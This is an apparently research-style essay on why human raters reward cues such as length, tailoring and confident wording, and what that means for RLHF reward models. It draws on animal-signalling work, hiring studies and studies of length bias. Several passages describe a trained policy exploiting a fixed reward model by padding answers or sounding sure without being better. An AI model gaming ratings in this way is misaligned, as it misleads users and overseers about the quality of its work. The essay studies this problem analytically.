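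People's preferences are often less limited than that. Lee and Livesey note that in most human experiments, responses keep rising towards the extremes, because people work out a rule such as "the bluer ones belong in this group" and find it easiest to apply to the most extreme cases. In their own experiments, people learned to sort patterns of coloured circles that differed slightly in hue and size. Those who could use their rule throughout the later test responded more accurately the more extreme the pattern was, while those whose rule applied to only half the test patterns showed a peak shift. A rater who has settled on "the fuller the better" would presumably behave like the first group and keep preferring longer outputs, however long they became.

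The kind of cue may matter as well. *A century of generalization* (Ghirlanda and Enquist, 2003) reviewed experiments on animals from insects to humans. Responses often kept rising beyond the familiar range when a stimulus grew more intense, but peaked near the familiar stimulus when the change only rearranged the same amount of stimulation, as a change of hue does. Length looks more like intensity, since a longer answer adds more of the same, but the review concerns stimulation of the sense organs, so extending it to text is a guess. Ghirlanda and Enquist also found no difference in principle between peak shift and supernormal stimulation, and the patterns were much the same for learned and inherited responses. This is a further reason not to take a supernormal response as proof of sensory exploitation.

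A judge that never updates is especially easy to exploit. In *Spectacular phenomena and limits to rationality in genetic and cultural evolution*, Enquist, Arak and colleagues (2002) simulated a game in which an "actor" can take various appearances and a "reactor" decides how much effort to spend on it. The reactor does best with an effort of 0.5, but the actor always gains from more effort. As in the simulations by Henshaw and colleagues, responses to appearances not yet in use drifted until some were too strong, and actors that happened on one of these appearances spread. Actors extracted more effort when more appearances were available.

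When the researchers used a small neural network as the reactor and stopped it from evolving, the actors became even better at manipulating it. The standard RLHF recipe similarly keeps the reward model fixed while the policy trains. Enquist and colleagues recount a fruit-fly experiment with a comparable result. The experimenter let males evolve for 30 to 40 generations but prevented the females from evolving. The males became better at obtaining matings, and the females exposed to them died at higher rates.

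### Two worlds with the same ratings

An invented example shows why ratings alone cannot reveal whether a cue is correlated with quality. The cue *c* and the quality *q* of each answer are measured in standard deviations from their averages, and both follow a bell curve. The correlation between cue and quality is 0.5 in world A and zero in world B. Raters who see only the answer give it a rating of 0.5*c* in both worlds.

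In world A this is the best possible rating based on the cue, because an answer with *c* units of it has an expected quality of 0.5*c*. The answer with more of the cue is better in two out of three pairs. Choosing the answer with the most cue out of sixteen gains about 0.88 standard deviations of quality, because the highest of sixteen draws is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean and expected quality rises by half as much as the cue. In world B the answer with more of the cue is better in only half of pairs, and choosing among sixteen gains nothing. The ratings are identical in both worlds, so a developer would fit the same reward model to them.

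If the policy now adds three units of the cue to every answer without changing its quality, ratings rise by 1.5 in both worlds. World A's raters were right about the old answers, but their rule depended on a correlation that the new answers no longer have.

The exact solution described earlier does not produce this outcome in world A by itself. If training only reweighted the starting model's answers until they averaged three more units of the cue, quality would also rise by 1.5, provided the correlation held among extreme answers. Ratings rise without the matching gain in quality when the correlation fails at the extremes, or when the model learns to produce the cue without the quality. This second case is likely in practice because training adjusts a model's parameters instead of choosing among finished answers, and padding an answer is usually easier to learn than improving it.

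Dance flies provide an animal version of world A. Males trade prey for matings and prefer females with large abdomens. Enquist and colleagues explain that in *Rhamphomyia sociabilis*, a large abdomen reliably indicates that a female's eggs are well developed. Females of *R. longicauda* can inflate their abdomens, so a male who prefers large ones may give his prey to a female whose eggs are not ready.

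### Inference, distortion and liking

A cue can raise a rating in three ways. In *inference*, the rater takes the cue as evidence of quality, which is the indicator explanation. In *distortion*, the cue changes how good the answer seems, as when smooth prose makes an argument feel sound. In *liking*, the rater enjoys the cue itself, whether or not it is related to quality. Distortion and liking are both receiver biases, but information affects them differently.

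Suppose an inference rater in world A also receives a report *s* on the answer's quality, with random error of variance *v*. From the cue alone the rater expects a quality of 0.5*c*, with a variance of 1 − 0.5² = 0.75 around that expectation. The best estimate weights each source by the other's uncertainty:

$$\hat{q} = \frac{v \cdot 0.5c + 0.75\,s}{0.75 + v}.$$

The weight on the cue is therefore 0.5*v*/(0.75 + *v*), which shrinks to zero as the report becomes exact. A rater who likes the cue learns just as much from the report but adds 0.5*c* for liking it, so the weight stays at 0.5 however exact the report is.

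In the distortion case, a rater in world B forms an impression equal to the true quality, plus *c*, plus random error of variance 1, without knowing that the impression includes *c*. Without a report, the rater's estimate is half the impression, so the cue again has a weight of 0.5. A report reduces that weight to *v*/(2*v* + 1). The table compares the three raters on answers of equal quality that differ only in the cue.

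| Information given to the rater | Inference | Distortion | Liking |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Report with error variance 3 | 0.4 | 0.43 | 0.5 |
| Report with error variance 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.17 | 0.5 |
| Exact report | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| No report, but a believed warning that the cue is uninformative | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Raters' reports barely help to distinguish inference from distortion, but warning raters that the cue is irrelevant can. An inference rater who believes the warning stops counting the cue. A distortion rater also agrees that the cue is irrelevant, but still trusts an impression that the cue has already affected. The 0.5 in the last row applies to a distortion rater who makes no correction. A rater who knew how far off the impression was could subtract the error, but few people are likely to know that.

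An experiment on the *halo effect*, the influence of an overall impression on judgements of particular traits, suggests how hard such self-correction is. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *The Halo Effect*, distinguish two forms of the effect. People who like someone may infer that the person's unknown traits are good too, or their liking may distort how they judge traits they can see. To test for distortion, the researchers showed 118 students a seven-minute interview with a Belgian lecturer who behaved either warmly or coldly, then asked them how appealing they found his looks, mannerisms and accent.

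Most students who saw the warm version found his appearance appealing, while most who saw the cold version found it irritating. Other students watched the same recordings without sound and rated his looks and mannerisms almost equally in both, so the difference came from what he said. Most students denied that their liking for him had influenced their other ratings. Those who saw the cold version thought instead that his looks, mannerisms and accent had made them like him less.

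There is no correct answer to how appealing an accent is, so these ratings cannot be wrong in the way that choosing Venus over Mercury is. The researchers also did not warn anyone beforehand. Nisbett and Wilson also describe an experiment by Landy and Sigall that is closer to the rating of text. Male students who had a whole essay in front of them still gave it higher marks when they believed that an attractive woman had written it, and the difference was especially large when the essay was poor.

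### Four tests

In the *validity test*, a researcher measures whether the cue correlates with quality in outputs that nobody has optimised for ratings. This separates world A from world B. The outputs must be unoptimised because once a policy has learned to produce the cue without the quality, its outputs are little evidence of whether the raters' rule was once sound. The measure of quality must also be independent of the cue. If the experts who judge quality like long answers, length will appear valid even when it is not.

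Raters do not necessarily use a valid cue as evidence, as the guppies' orange spots showed. They may also use an invalid cue as evidence rather than simply liking it, because their beliefs about what it means may be outdated or mistaken. Economists who study discrimination have faced the same difficulty. They distinguish discrimination by taste, in which an employer dislikes a group, from statistical discrimination, in which an employer uses group membership as evidence of productivity. A common method is to compare employers' decisions with the groups' real performance and attribute to taste whatever performance does not explain.

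Bohren, Haggag and colleagues (2019), in *Inaccurate Statistical Discrimination*, point out that this works only if employers' beliefs are accurate. They reviewed 105 economics papers on discrimination and found that fewer than 7 per cent allowed for inaccurate beliefs. In their own experiment, participants acting as employers saw profiles of people who had answered a set of questions, then stated the highest wage they would pay each person. They offered Americans less than Indians, although the two groups had performed equally well. The usual method would count this as a dislike of Americans. But when the researchers asked the employers what scores they expected, they found that the employers wrongly believed Americans had done much worse.

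In the *known-quality test*, shown in the table, researchers give raters a reliable report of how good each answer is and check whether the cue still raises the rating. If the effect remains when the report is exact, that suggests liking. If it disappears, that suggests inference or distortion. Raters who distrust the report can produce a false result. An inference rater who treats an exact report as though its error variance were 3 keeps a weight of 0.4 on the cue and looks much like someone who enjoys it. Researchers can help separate the two by varying the report's reliability, because an inference rater who notices the change should rely less on the cue as the report improves. They can also ask raters how good they think an answer is, separately from which answer they prefer, as Bohren and colleagues did with expected scores.

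The report must also cover everything that the rating is meant to measure. Bohren and colleagues find that additional information separates taste from belief only if it is more of the same kind, such as more customer reviews. Adding a test score to a record of someone's education does not separate them. Likewise, a rater who knows that two answers are both correct may reasonably infer that the longer one is more instructive. If the rating is for usefulness, a check on correctness alone would misclassify this inference as liking.

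In the *warning test*, raters learn that the cue is uninformative but not how good any particular answer is. Bohren and colleagues did something similar in the last part of their experiment. They told employers each group's average performance, then asked for offers to ten more workers. The offers moved significantly in the direction correct beliefs would imply, so mistaken inference had been at least part of the cause.

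If a cue loses its effect after a warning, raters were probably treating it as evidence of quality, though they may still like it as much as before and be complying with what the researcher seems to want. If the cue keeps its effect, raters may like it, may have a distorted impression, or may not believe the warning. An effect that persists when raters believe the warning but disappears when they are told the quality fits distortion, which neither the warning nor the quality information could identify alone.

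The *origin test* is the counterpart of fitting plastic swords to swordless fish. A researcher checks whether the preference appears where the cue can't indicate quality, for example by asking people to choose between two passages of meaningless text that differ only in length or rhythm. If they still prefer the longer one, a general taste for length becomes more plausible. But they may have learned to associate length with quality and be applying that inference where it doesn't hold, just as the swordtails' preference may have been for large bodies. The test is therefore most convincing with people who have had little chance to learn the connection between the cue and quality.

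A negative result does not rule out liking either, because some pleasures depend on context, such as the pleasure of being agreed with, which a meaningless text cannot give. The reason a preference began can also differ from the reason it persists, as may be true for the yellow tail bands of the Mexican fish. Someone who learned to value detailed answers because they were usually right may come to enjoy the detail for itself. Telling that person exactly how good each answer is would then leave the preference unchanged, even though it began as a sound inference.

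## Tailored job applications: an informative cue that became cheap to produce

An employer choosing among applications from strangers is in much the same position as a rater, because both have to judge something they cannot see, such as an applicant's ability or an answer's correctness, from the text in front of them. In hiring, however, there are records from before and after language models made one cue, *tailoring*, almost effortless to produce. Tailoring is the extent to which an application addresses the particular job. Employers paid for it while it was informative and gave it much less weight afterwards, which makes this the clearest available example of the indicator explanation in people judging text.

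### Why a tailored application was informative

In 1973 the economist Michael Spence explained how a degree can help someone get a job even if the course taught nothing useful. If studying is harder for less able people, fewer of them will think a degree worth the trouble, so employers can treat a degree as a sign of ability. Biologists explain ornaments that are hard for an animal to grow or carry in the same way.

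A tailored job application can be evidence of an applicant's ability and interest. Sending the same letter to every employer takes seconds, but tailoring one requires reading the advertisement and thinking about the work. Able applicants find this easier and keen applicants have more to gain from it, so both are more likely to make the effort.

Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, express the part played by ability in a formula. For a worker of ability *a*, an effort of *e* costs

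$$C(e; a) = \frac{e^2}{2\exp(a)}.$$

A worker keeps adding effort until the burden of a little more equals the gain from it. If every unit of effort gains *m*, a worker of ability *a* chooses effort *e* = *m* exp(*a*), so a worker whose ability is one unit higher makes about 2.7 times the effort. Employers can read the result but cannot observe the effort itself.

### Before and after ChatGPT

Galdin and Silbert studied coding jobs on Freelancer.com, where workers apply with a short written proposal and a bid, the price they would charge. The data cover about 61,000 jobs and 2.7 million applications between January 2021 and July 2024. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and in April 2023 the platform gave many paying members a button that produced a proposal from the job description. Employers could not see who had used it.

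To measure tailoring, the researchers had a language model score each proposal from 0 to 2 on each of nine criteria. Five were specific to the job, such as whether the worker had clearly read the details, and counted double. The other four were relevant skills, relevant experience, clear English and a professional tone. A proposal that nearly duplicated another by the same worker scored zero on the five job-specific criteria. In a small check, the model's scores matched a human reader's at least as closely as two human readers' scores matched each other.

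Before ChatGPT, one standard deviation more tailoring raised a worker's chance of getting the job as much as cutting the bid by $25.67, on jobs with budgets of $30 to $250. By the spring and summer of 2024, it was worth only as much as a $14.85 cut. Tailoring scores had also become more spread out, so a standard deviation covered more points, and the weight employers put on each point had fallen by almost two-thirds. The wider spread also means that the drop can't be explained by proposals all looking alike.

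These proposals are an imperfect case for the validity test because workers were already writing them to please employers before ChatGPT, though they had no easy way to tailor them. Galdin and Silbert measured quality by whether the worker finished the job with a five-star review. Before ChatGPT, three more points of tailoring, about one standard deviation, were associated with a 5 percentage point higher chance of finishing with such a review. In 2024 they found no relationship. Employers who liked a proposal might also have rated the worker more generously, but that effect would probably have persisted after ChatGPT.

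The researchers also measured effort by the time between opening the advertisement and applying, which averaged a minute and a half before ChatGPT. Doubling this time was associated with a 3.5-point higher chance of a five-star job before ChatGPT and a 3.2-point higher chance in 2024. Effort therefore still predicted good work, but employers could no longer infer it from the text. Proposals from the platform's tool averaged 11.9 out of 18 for tailoring, compared with 5.2 for proposals before ChatGPT, and the tool's proposals tended to score lower when workers had spent longer on them.

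The job performance results cover only hired workers. Those hired despite a generic proposal probably had other strengths, so tailoring may have been more informative before ChatGPT than the figures suggest.

Before ChatGPT, a higher total on the five job-specific criteria raised a worker's chances of being hired, but a higher total on the other four, which included clear English and a professional tone, had no clear effect. Those two qualities should have helped too if employers had simply enjoyed polished writing.

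To estimate how losing the cue affects hiring, Galdin and Silbert modelled the pre-ChatGPT market and then removed written proposals. The simulated employers hired workers in the top fifth for ability 19 per cent less often and those in the bottom fifth 14 per cent more often. Abler workers tended to need higher pay, which put them at a disadvantage when employers had little besides price to judge by. Average wages fell by 5 per cent, which left employers about as well off as before despite the weaker hires.

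The simulation assumes a complete loss of the cue, which goes further than what happened on the platform. It also depends on the model's estimates of ability, which are based on workers' bids and effort. Tailoring and ability correlate at 0.55 in the model, close to the 0.5 in the invented world A, but this figure assumes that more able workers find it easier to put in effort. The five-star reviews are better evidence that the cue was valid.

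### How quickly employers adjusted

Cui, Dias and Ye (*Signaling in the Age of AI*, 2025) studied the launch of the same tool using 5.5 million applications for web programming and internet marketing jobs. They measured tailoring by counting the keywords a letter shared with the job description, so their results do not depend on a language model's judgement. Using the tool raised this measure by 1.36 standard deviations.

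At first, using the tool seems to have raised a worker's chance of being contacted by an employer by an estimated 3.6 percentage points, from a base of 7 per cent, though the estimate is imprecise. The advantage faded after two months, although the letters stayed just as tailored. Over the whole period after the launch, the link between tailoring and being contacted was 51 per cent weaker than before the launch, and the link between tailoring and receiving a job offer was 79 per cent weaker. Employers relied about 5 per cent more on the platform's ranking of workers by past reviews when deciding whom to contact. The shares of jobs that employers filled and that workers completed did not noticeably change.

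Cui and colleagues explain the discount with a model in which a letter's quality is the worker's productivity plus random variation, plus a fixed boost if the worker used AI. Suppose productivity and the random variation each have a standard deviation of 1, half the workers have the tool, and the boost is 1. Before the tool existed, an employer's best estimate from a letter two units above average was that the worker's productivity was 1 unit above average. With the tool available, there is a 68 per cent chance that AI helped with the same letter, and the best estimate drops to 0.66. A worker who wrote the letter unaided is discounted equally, because the employer cannot tell whether AI was used.

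About 17 per cent of letters after the launch came from the tool. If those letters gained 1.36 standard deviations and nothing else changed, the model implies that the weight employers put on tailoring should have fallen by roughly a fifth. It fell by much more, possibly because workers were also using ChatGPT outside the platform, where the researchers could not observe it, and because the tool helped weak writers most, which made letters less informative than a fixed boost would. Employers may also have overreacted.

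The arrival of these tools worked as an informal warning test, because it gave employers good reason to suspect that tailoring had become uninformative, though nobody told them so. In Galdin and Silbert's monthly figures, three more points of tailoring raised the chance of being hired by 30 to 40 per cent before ChatGPT. The effect began to shrink soon after ChatGPT's release and fell to about 10 per cent once the platform had its own tool. We would expect this decline if employers had valued tailoring as evidence about the applicant, but not if they had liked tailored letters for their own sake.

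Employers might instead have been reading less carefully, since the average job attracted 63 applications after ChatGPT's release, up from 29. Galdin and Silbert partly allowed for this by counting only applications that employers appeared to have looked at. Neither study rules out that employers' liking for tailored letters wore off as the letters became common. Employers in 2024 were still paying $14.85 for a cue that no longer predicted five-star work. They may not have finished adjusting, tailoring may still have provided information that the star ratings didn't capture, or part of the original preference may always have been a liking for tailoring itself.

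### Telling recruiters who used ChatGPT

We can only guess what employers in the Freelancer.com records knew about AI. In *Labor Market Signals*, Abbas Nejad, Musillo and colleagues controlled that knowledge directly. They first had 137 students at two Dutch universities write cover letters to one of four large companies, and gave some of the students access to ChatGPT. Recruiters from the companies, who did not know about the experiment, rated the letters written with ChatGPT's help 0.22 standard deviations higher on average, a difference of borderline statistical significance. Weaker letters gained the most.

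However, the recruiters were no more likely to want to interview these applicants. ChatGPT had mainly improved the opening and closing paragraphs, whereas interview decisions depended more on clarity and on how applicants explained their motivation. When the researchers had ChatGPT mark the letters too, it consistently favoured those it had helped to write. A similar bias could have inflated Galdin and Silbert's scores for AI-written proposals, but the keyword counts from the same platform show the same decline in employers' response.

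In the second experiment, 401 recruiters each marked five of these letters for a fixed fee. Of all the participants in these studies, they are the most like paid raters. One group received no information about ChatGPT. Another was told that some of the letters had been written with it, and had to guess which. Their guesses were right 49 per cent of the time, no better than chance, and their marks did not differ significantly from the first group's. This was a weak version of the warning test. Recruiters already believed that 61 per cent of applicants used language models, so they learned little from the warning, and they were not told that a good letter was uninformative.

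A third group learned exactly which letters had involved ChatGPT. They gave letters written without it higher marks on most components than the group that had to guess, and were more likely to want to interview the applicant. The difference was clearest for the best letters but was not significant for the overall mark across all letters. Most differences from the uninformed group were not significant either. Marks for letters written with ChatGPT's help barely changed.

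Inference can explain why only the unaided letters gained. A recruiter who thinks there is a 61 per cent chance that AI helped has already discounted the letter heavily, so learning that it did not help shifts the belief more (61 points) than learning that it did (39 points). Yet the informed recruiters also gave the unaided letters higher marks for layout and clarity, which do not depend on who wrote the letter. This looks more like the halo effect, or a liking for human work, than inference. The experiment therefore supports the indicator explanation less clearly than the market data do.

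### When text no longer proves thought

Zachary Wojtowicz and Simon DeDeo describe the general form of this mechanism in *Undermining Mental Proof*. When merely saying so would not be believable, people often need to convince strangers of something about their own minds, such as that they care or understand, through actions that would be hard to fake. Some of these actions are *costly signals*, like the degree in Spence's example. Others are *proofs of knowledge*, which someone without the knowledge could hardly produce, such as a candidate's answer to an obscure technical question in an interview. A thoughtful e-mail to a company used to be both a costly signal and a proof of knowledge.

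AI weakens a costly signal by reducing the differences in cost between workers. A lower cost alone need not destroy the signal. In Galdin and Silbert's formula, halving everyone's cost of effort doubles everyone's effort, so the abler worker still puts in 2.7 times as much effort as the less able one. The signal collapses if a tool lets everyone produce the same letter at the same cost.

Some help with writing may therefore do no harm. *Screening AI-equipped applicants* (2026) notes that the effects of AI writing assistance are not all negative. Cui and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Emma Wiles and colleagues in which a tool that mainly corrected spelling and grammar helped workers get hired without making employers less satisfied. Wojtowicz and DeDeo cite a similar finding that people thought an apology less sincere if the writer had relied heavily on AI, but did not mind light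 corrections, presumably because the writer still had to think about what to say.

Proof of knowledge is closer to what raters look for in an answer. A person who can list the planets' orbital distances has probably learned other things about the planets too, so the list is a reasonable sign that they know astronomy. But a language model can produce the list and still get the question about Mercury wrong.

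### Why raters may not adjust as employers did

An employer who hires the wrong person bears the consequences, but can limit them by trying the person out first. In Tuck School of Business' *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?*, Galdin suggests hiring a worker for the first 10 per cent of a job before offering the rest. Raters usually don't bear the consequences of a bad choice, so they have less opportunity to discover that a cue no longer indicates quality and less reason to care.

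But employers probably didn't learn mainly from bad hires. The 33,112 jobs posted before ChatGPT in Galdin and Silbert's data came from 19,573 employers, an average of fewer than two each, though some employers will have posted other kinds of job too. Many must have discounted tailoring because they had heard about ChatGPT, had used it themselves or had noticed how many applications suddenly looked tailored. Raters can learn in these ways too, but they may not apply what they know because they have no stake in the outcome.

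Raters of model outputs also know that a machine wrote both answers, so apparent effort should not count as evidence for either. If they still reward it, they may be applying a habit formed on human writing, or they may like the result itself. These hiring studies can't distinguish between the two explanations, because the employers and recruiters were judging people.

Even if raters adjust, the reward model will not adjust by itself. Employers on Freelancer.com changed their behaviour within months, but a reward model trained on their choices from 2022 would have kept assigning tailoring a value of $25.67 until someone retrained it on new choices.

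## Length: the preference for longer answers

Early RLHF models wrote longer answers after training, and researchers mostly dismissed this as a side effect of the training algorithm. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much of the reward gained in training came from the extra length. They trained small Llama models on three sets of comparisons. WebGPT contained human raters' choices between answers to open-ended questions. In Stack, the preferred answer was the one with more upvotes on a technical forum. In RLCD, it was the one a language model wrote when instructed to be helpful.

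Training lengthened the average WebGPT answer from 100 to 230 tokens (the word fragments in which models produce text). The researchers sorted answers into bands 20 tokens wide and compared scores before and after training within each band. If training had improved the answers in ways other than length, scores should have risen within the bands too. On WebGPT, such rises accounted for only 2 per cent of the gain in reward. This figure is based on limited data because few answers from before and after training had similar lengths, but a run with a stronger drift penalty still gave only 15 per cent. The shares were 27 per cent on RLCD and 53 per cent on Stack, where answers were near the length limit before training.

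Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with a formula that scored an answer only by how close it came to a target length. Language models acting as judges preferred the resulting model's WebGPT answers to the starting model's 56 per cent of the time, compared with 58 per cent for answers from a model trained with the ordinary reward model. The judges' own preference for length may explain part of this result, but it can't explain all of it, because choosing the longest of eight answers from the starting model produced longer text than training on the formula did, yet won only 48 per cent of comparisons.

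In the WebGPT data, human raters chose the longer answer only 55.7 per cent of the time, which would correspond to a score gap of about 0.23 points in the Bradley-Terry model if the answers were otherwise equal. Yet the fitted reward model's scores had a correlation of 0.72 with length among answers to the same question. The model had learned little from most comparisons, and its most confident predictions, including the wrong ones, usually favoured the longer answer. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (Oprea and Bâra, 2026) found that length alone had only a weak effect in a widely used Anthropic preference dataset. Much of the padding that RLHF produced may therefore have come from reward models that exaggerated a mild human preference.

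### Reversing which answer is longer

More recent studies have looked at the human preference directly. In *JUDGMENTBENCH*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 51 practising lawyers to judge answers to 30 legal tasks, such as drafting counter-arguments to a brief. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the answers, with instructions to make each one excellent, good or intermediate in depth, precision, completeness and three other respects. A "better" answer in this study is therefore one written under more demanding instructions, although a lawyer with over 30 years' experience reviewed the method and found the differences realistic.

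The better answer was also the longer one in 99.3 per cent of comparisons, and an excellent answer was typically twice as long as an intermediate one. The lawyers preferred the better answer in 66.9 per cent of comparisons. They weren't just choosing the longer answer, since that would have given them the better one almost every time. A larger gap in length did not make them noticeably more likely to choose the better answer, which they preferred in 64 per cent of the pairs with the smallest gaps and 66 per cent of those with the largest.

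To find out how much length had contributed, the researchers kept each excellent answer and had the model write a new version of the weaker one, approximately reversing the difference in length. If the excellent answer had 1,500 words and the weaker one 800, the new version would have about 2,200. Twelve of the lawyers returned and judged 300 of these altered pairs, all of which they had seen in their original form. Their preference for the excellent answer fell from 70.3 per cent to 43.7 per cent.

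Yang and colleagues interpret the fall with a simple model. Let *L* be the advantage of being the longer answer and *Q* the advantage of everything else about the excellent answer. Then

$$p_{\text{before}} = 0.5 + Q + L, \qquad p_{\text{after}} = 0.5 + Q - L.$$

Solving these gives 13.3 percentage points for *L* and 7.0 for *Q*, so length is associated with about 66 per cent of the original advantage over chance. The estimate is rough because there were only twelve lawyers, and its 95 per cent interval is about 44 to 94 per cent.

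The researchers caution that even this does not isolate length, because rewriting a weak answer to make it longer may also have added useful analysis or changed its quality in other ways. A lawyer who switched to the longer version may have been rewarding its length or the added analysis.

The lawyers also worked fast. Their median time per comparison was under two minutes, although in half the pairs the answers differed by roughly 600 words or more. Yang and colleagues suggest that some of this speed may come from shortcuts such as favouring the longer output. A lawyer who skims can still see which document is longer and may infer, somewhat carelessly, that it is more thorough.

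### Seven languages and five criteria

Haste is a less likely explanation for the results in *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026). The 15 annotators spent an average of 12 minutes on each pair of answers, checked facts where necessary and wrote a reason for every choice. They judged 2,205 pairs in seven languages on five criteria. On average they favoured the longer answer 60.2 per cent of the time, with a tie counting as half a vote for each answer.

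The preference was strongest for overall quality (67.8 per cent) and relevance (65.4 per cent), meaning how well the answer completed the user's request. It was weaker for naturalness (59.4 per cent) and truthfulness (57.2 per cent), and almost absent for safety (51.0 per cent). This is partly because the annotators declared a tie in 95 per cent of safety judgements and 72 per cent of truthfulness judgements, which pulls both figures towards 50.

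The differences between languages were larger. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that favoured the longer answer, for the annotators and for twelve language models that judged the same pairs.

| Language | People, all criteria | People, overall quality | Model judges, all criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 53.9 | 60.9 | 61.4 |
| French | 60.5 | 78.0 | 63.6 |
| Hindi | 77.0 | 86.7 | 74.2 |
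| Norwegian | 52.7 | 58.3 | 61.6 |
| Spanish | 53.6 | 58.4 | 62.5 |
| Urdu | 63.9 | 68.5 | 72.1 |
| Yoruba | 59.5 | 63.9 | 58.8 |
| Average | 60.2 | 67.8 | 64.9 |

If people simply enjoyed long answers, we might expect the preference to be about as strong in Norwegian as in Hindi. But the languages also differed in other ways. Only one annotator judged each pair, so a few people's habits could account for much of a language's figure. In every language except English, GPT-4o-mini wrote the longest answers on average, so annotators who thought its Hindi was better than the other models' would appear to favour length.

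Ten of the twelve model judges favoured longer answers more than people did. The excess was largest for GPT-4o-mini, at 11 points, and under 3 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro. On overall quality, model judges and people hardly differed when the two answers were within 25 per cent in length, but the gap reached 9 points when one answer was at least twice as long. When annotators called a tie but a model judge chose a winner, it chose the longer answer 69 per cent of the time. Developers who replace raters with model judges may therefore strengthen the preference for longer answers. Mikhailov and colleagues caution, as the legal study did, that length and content varied together.

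### Is length informative about quality?

The validity test is whether longer answers are better when nobody has optimised them for ratings. The evidence is indirect, but it mostly suggests that length indicates how complete an answer is. In the Stack data, the longer of two forum answers had more upvotes 59.6 per cent of the time, though upvotes are also a kind of rating. In the legal study, a model wrote more when instructed to do better work, presumably because covering more points takes more words. The PRIMEAPE annotators' stronger preference for length when judging relevance is also consistent with length indicating completeness.

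The evidence that longer answers are more often correct is weaker, and they may even be less often correct. *Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 26,804 choices that clinicians made between models' answers to medical questions. The preferred answers tended to be longer, but clinicians failed 49.6 per cent of long answers for accuracy, compared with 24.1 per cent of short ones. Length may not have caused the errors, because the models answered different mixes of questions, and harder questions, such as interpreting heart traces from images, may have drawn longer answers.

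Length probably becomes a less valid indicator of quality once a policy can gain reward by adding words. The length-only experiment by Singhal and colleagues shows this on a small scale. RLCD answers trained with the drift penalty averaged 98 tokens and beat the starting model's 64 per cent of the time, while those trained without it averaged 163 tokens and won only 51 per cent of the time. The researchers suggest that the penalty had steered training towards more descriptive answers and away from repetitive ones. The win rate fell less on WebGPT, from 56 to 53 per cent, and hardly at all on Stack.

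### What people take length to mean

Whether raters use length as evidence depends on what they believe about it. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked people to estimate the probability that a model's answer was correct. In the length experiment, 179 participants saw answers with a long explanation, a short one or none. For one of the models, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34. The researchers varied the explanation but kept the answer the same, so the explanation's length could not indicate whether the answer was right.

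Participants nevertheless gave higher probabilities when the explanation was longer, but they became no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Given a random pair of one correct and one incorrect answer, they assigned the correct one the higher probability about 54 per cent of the time with long explanations and 57 per cent with none, where guessing would give 50. Enjoyment of longer text does not easily explain this result, because participants were asked whether answers were correct, not which ones they liked. The experiment can't show whether they inferred correctness from length or whether length distorted their judgement.

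*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports a related effect, in which adding an explanation made people rely more on a model's answer whether the answer was right or wrong. The study compared answers with and without explanations but did not vary their length.

The medical data come closest to a known-quality test, because the clinicians who chose between two answers also scored both for accuracy and harmlessness. They chose the answer they had scored as less accurate in only 2.1 per cent of comparisons, but in another 37 per cent they had scored both as equally accurate, so something other than accuracy must have decided the choice. Elhassan and colleagues found that a statistical model predicted the choices better when it combined the accuracy and harmlessness scores with length, clarity and completeness than when it used those two scores alone.

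That does not show that the clinicians liked length itself. The analysis grouped length with clarity and completeness, and a clinician may reasonably prefer the more complete of two equally accurate answers. The accuracy scores were also the clinicians' own opinions, so if a long answer seemed more accurate than it was, that would distort both the scores and the choice.

### The missing experiment

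No published study appears to have given raters reliable information about the quality of two answers and then measured whether length still affected their choice. None appears to have tested the effect of warning raters that length was uninformative, either. Such studies could prepare their answer pairs the way *Judging the Judges* (2026) did. In 50 of its pairs, the longer answer added elaboration but no new facts, while in others the longer answer was more complete. Three of the model judges could recognise missing content, picking the complete answers over shortened ones 88 to 100 per cent of the time, but they still tended to prefer the padded answers.

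Three groups of human raters could judge the same padded pairs. The first group would receive no extra information, the second would be told that length was unrelated to quality in these answers, and the third that experts had found the two answers in each pair equally correct and useful. A preference for padding based on inference should disappear in both informed groups. One based on distortion should disappear only in the third group, and one based on liking should remain in both. The researchers would also have to ask raters whether they believed this information, and include some pairs of equal length but unequal quality to check that the informed raters were still reading. If 60 per cent of uninformed choices favoured the padded answer, about 400 independent judgements per group would usually be enough to detect a fall to 50 per cent.

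Until someone runs such an experiment, the indicator explanation fits the preference for length better, though the evidence for it is only moderate. Longer answers often do contain more of what the user asked for, and people given a longer explanation think the answer is more likely to be right. Distortion is the main rival and fits the second finding equally well. There is less evidence for liking, mostly because nobody has tested for it.

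The lawyers' switch to the longer answers counts against a purely evidential reading. By 2026 most raters must have known that language models can add words with no effort, and the employers on Freelancer.com discounted tailoring within months of learning something similar. The lawyers had less at stake than an employer and may have seen real content in the extra words, but the longer answers may also have appealed to them in a way that knowing how easily models add words does not remove.

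## Confidence: the preference for answers that sound sure

The wrong answer about Venus may have been appealing partly because of the word "certainly", which adds almost nothing to its length. Psychologists use the term *confidence heuristic* for the habit of judging confident speakers to be knowledgeable. The habit rests on the assumption that people sound surer when they have better grounds for what they say.

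Between people, that assumption is often right. In *The Persuasive Power of Knowledge*, Pulford, Colman and colleagues (2018) asked pairs of students to identify a suspect among nine photographs. Each student privately saw a composite picture of the suspect, but only one student's picture was a good likeness. The pair could talk for two minutes, and they earned most if both picked the suspect and nothing if they picked different faces. The student with the good likeness prevailed in 61 per cent of trials and the student with the poor one in 32 per cent. With simple shapes instead of faces, the figures were 86 and 8 per cent. The effect was similar when pairs typed messages instead of talking, so wording alone can convey who knows more.

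The heuristic works when speaker and listener want the same thing. Pulford and colleagues give the counterexample of a used-car dealer, whose interests differ from the buyer's, so the dealer's confidence should not persuade the buyer. A policy in training resembles the dealer more than the students, because training rewards it for persuading raters even when its answer is wrong.

### Advisers and witnesses

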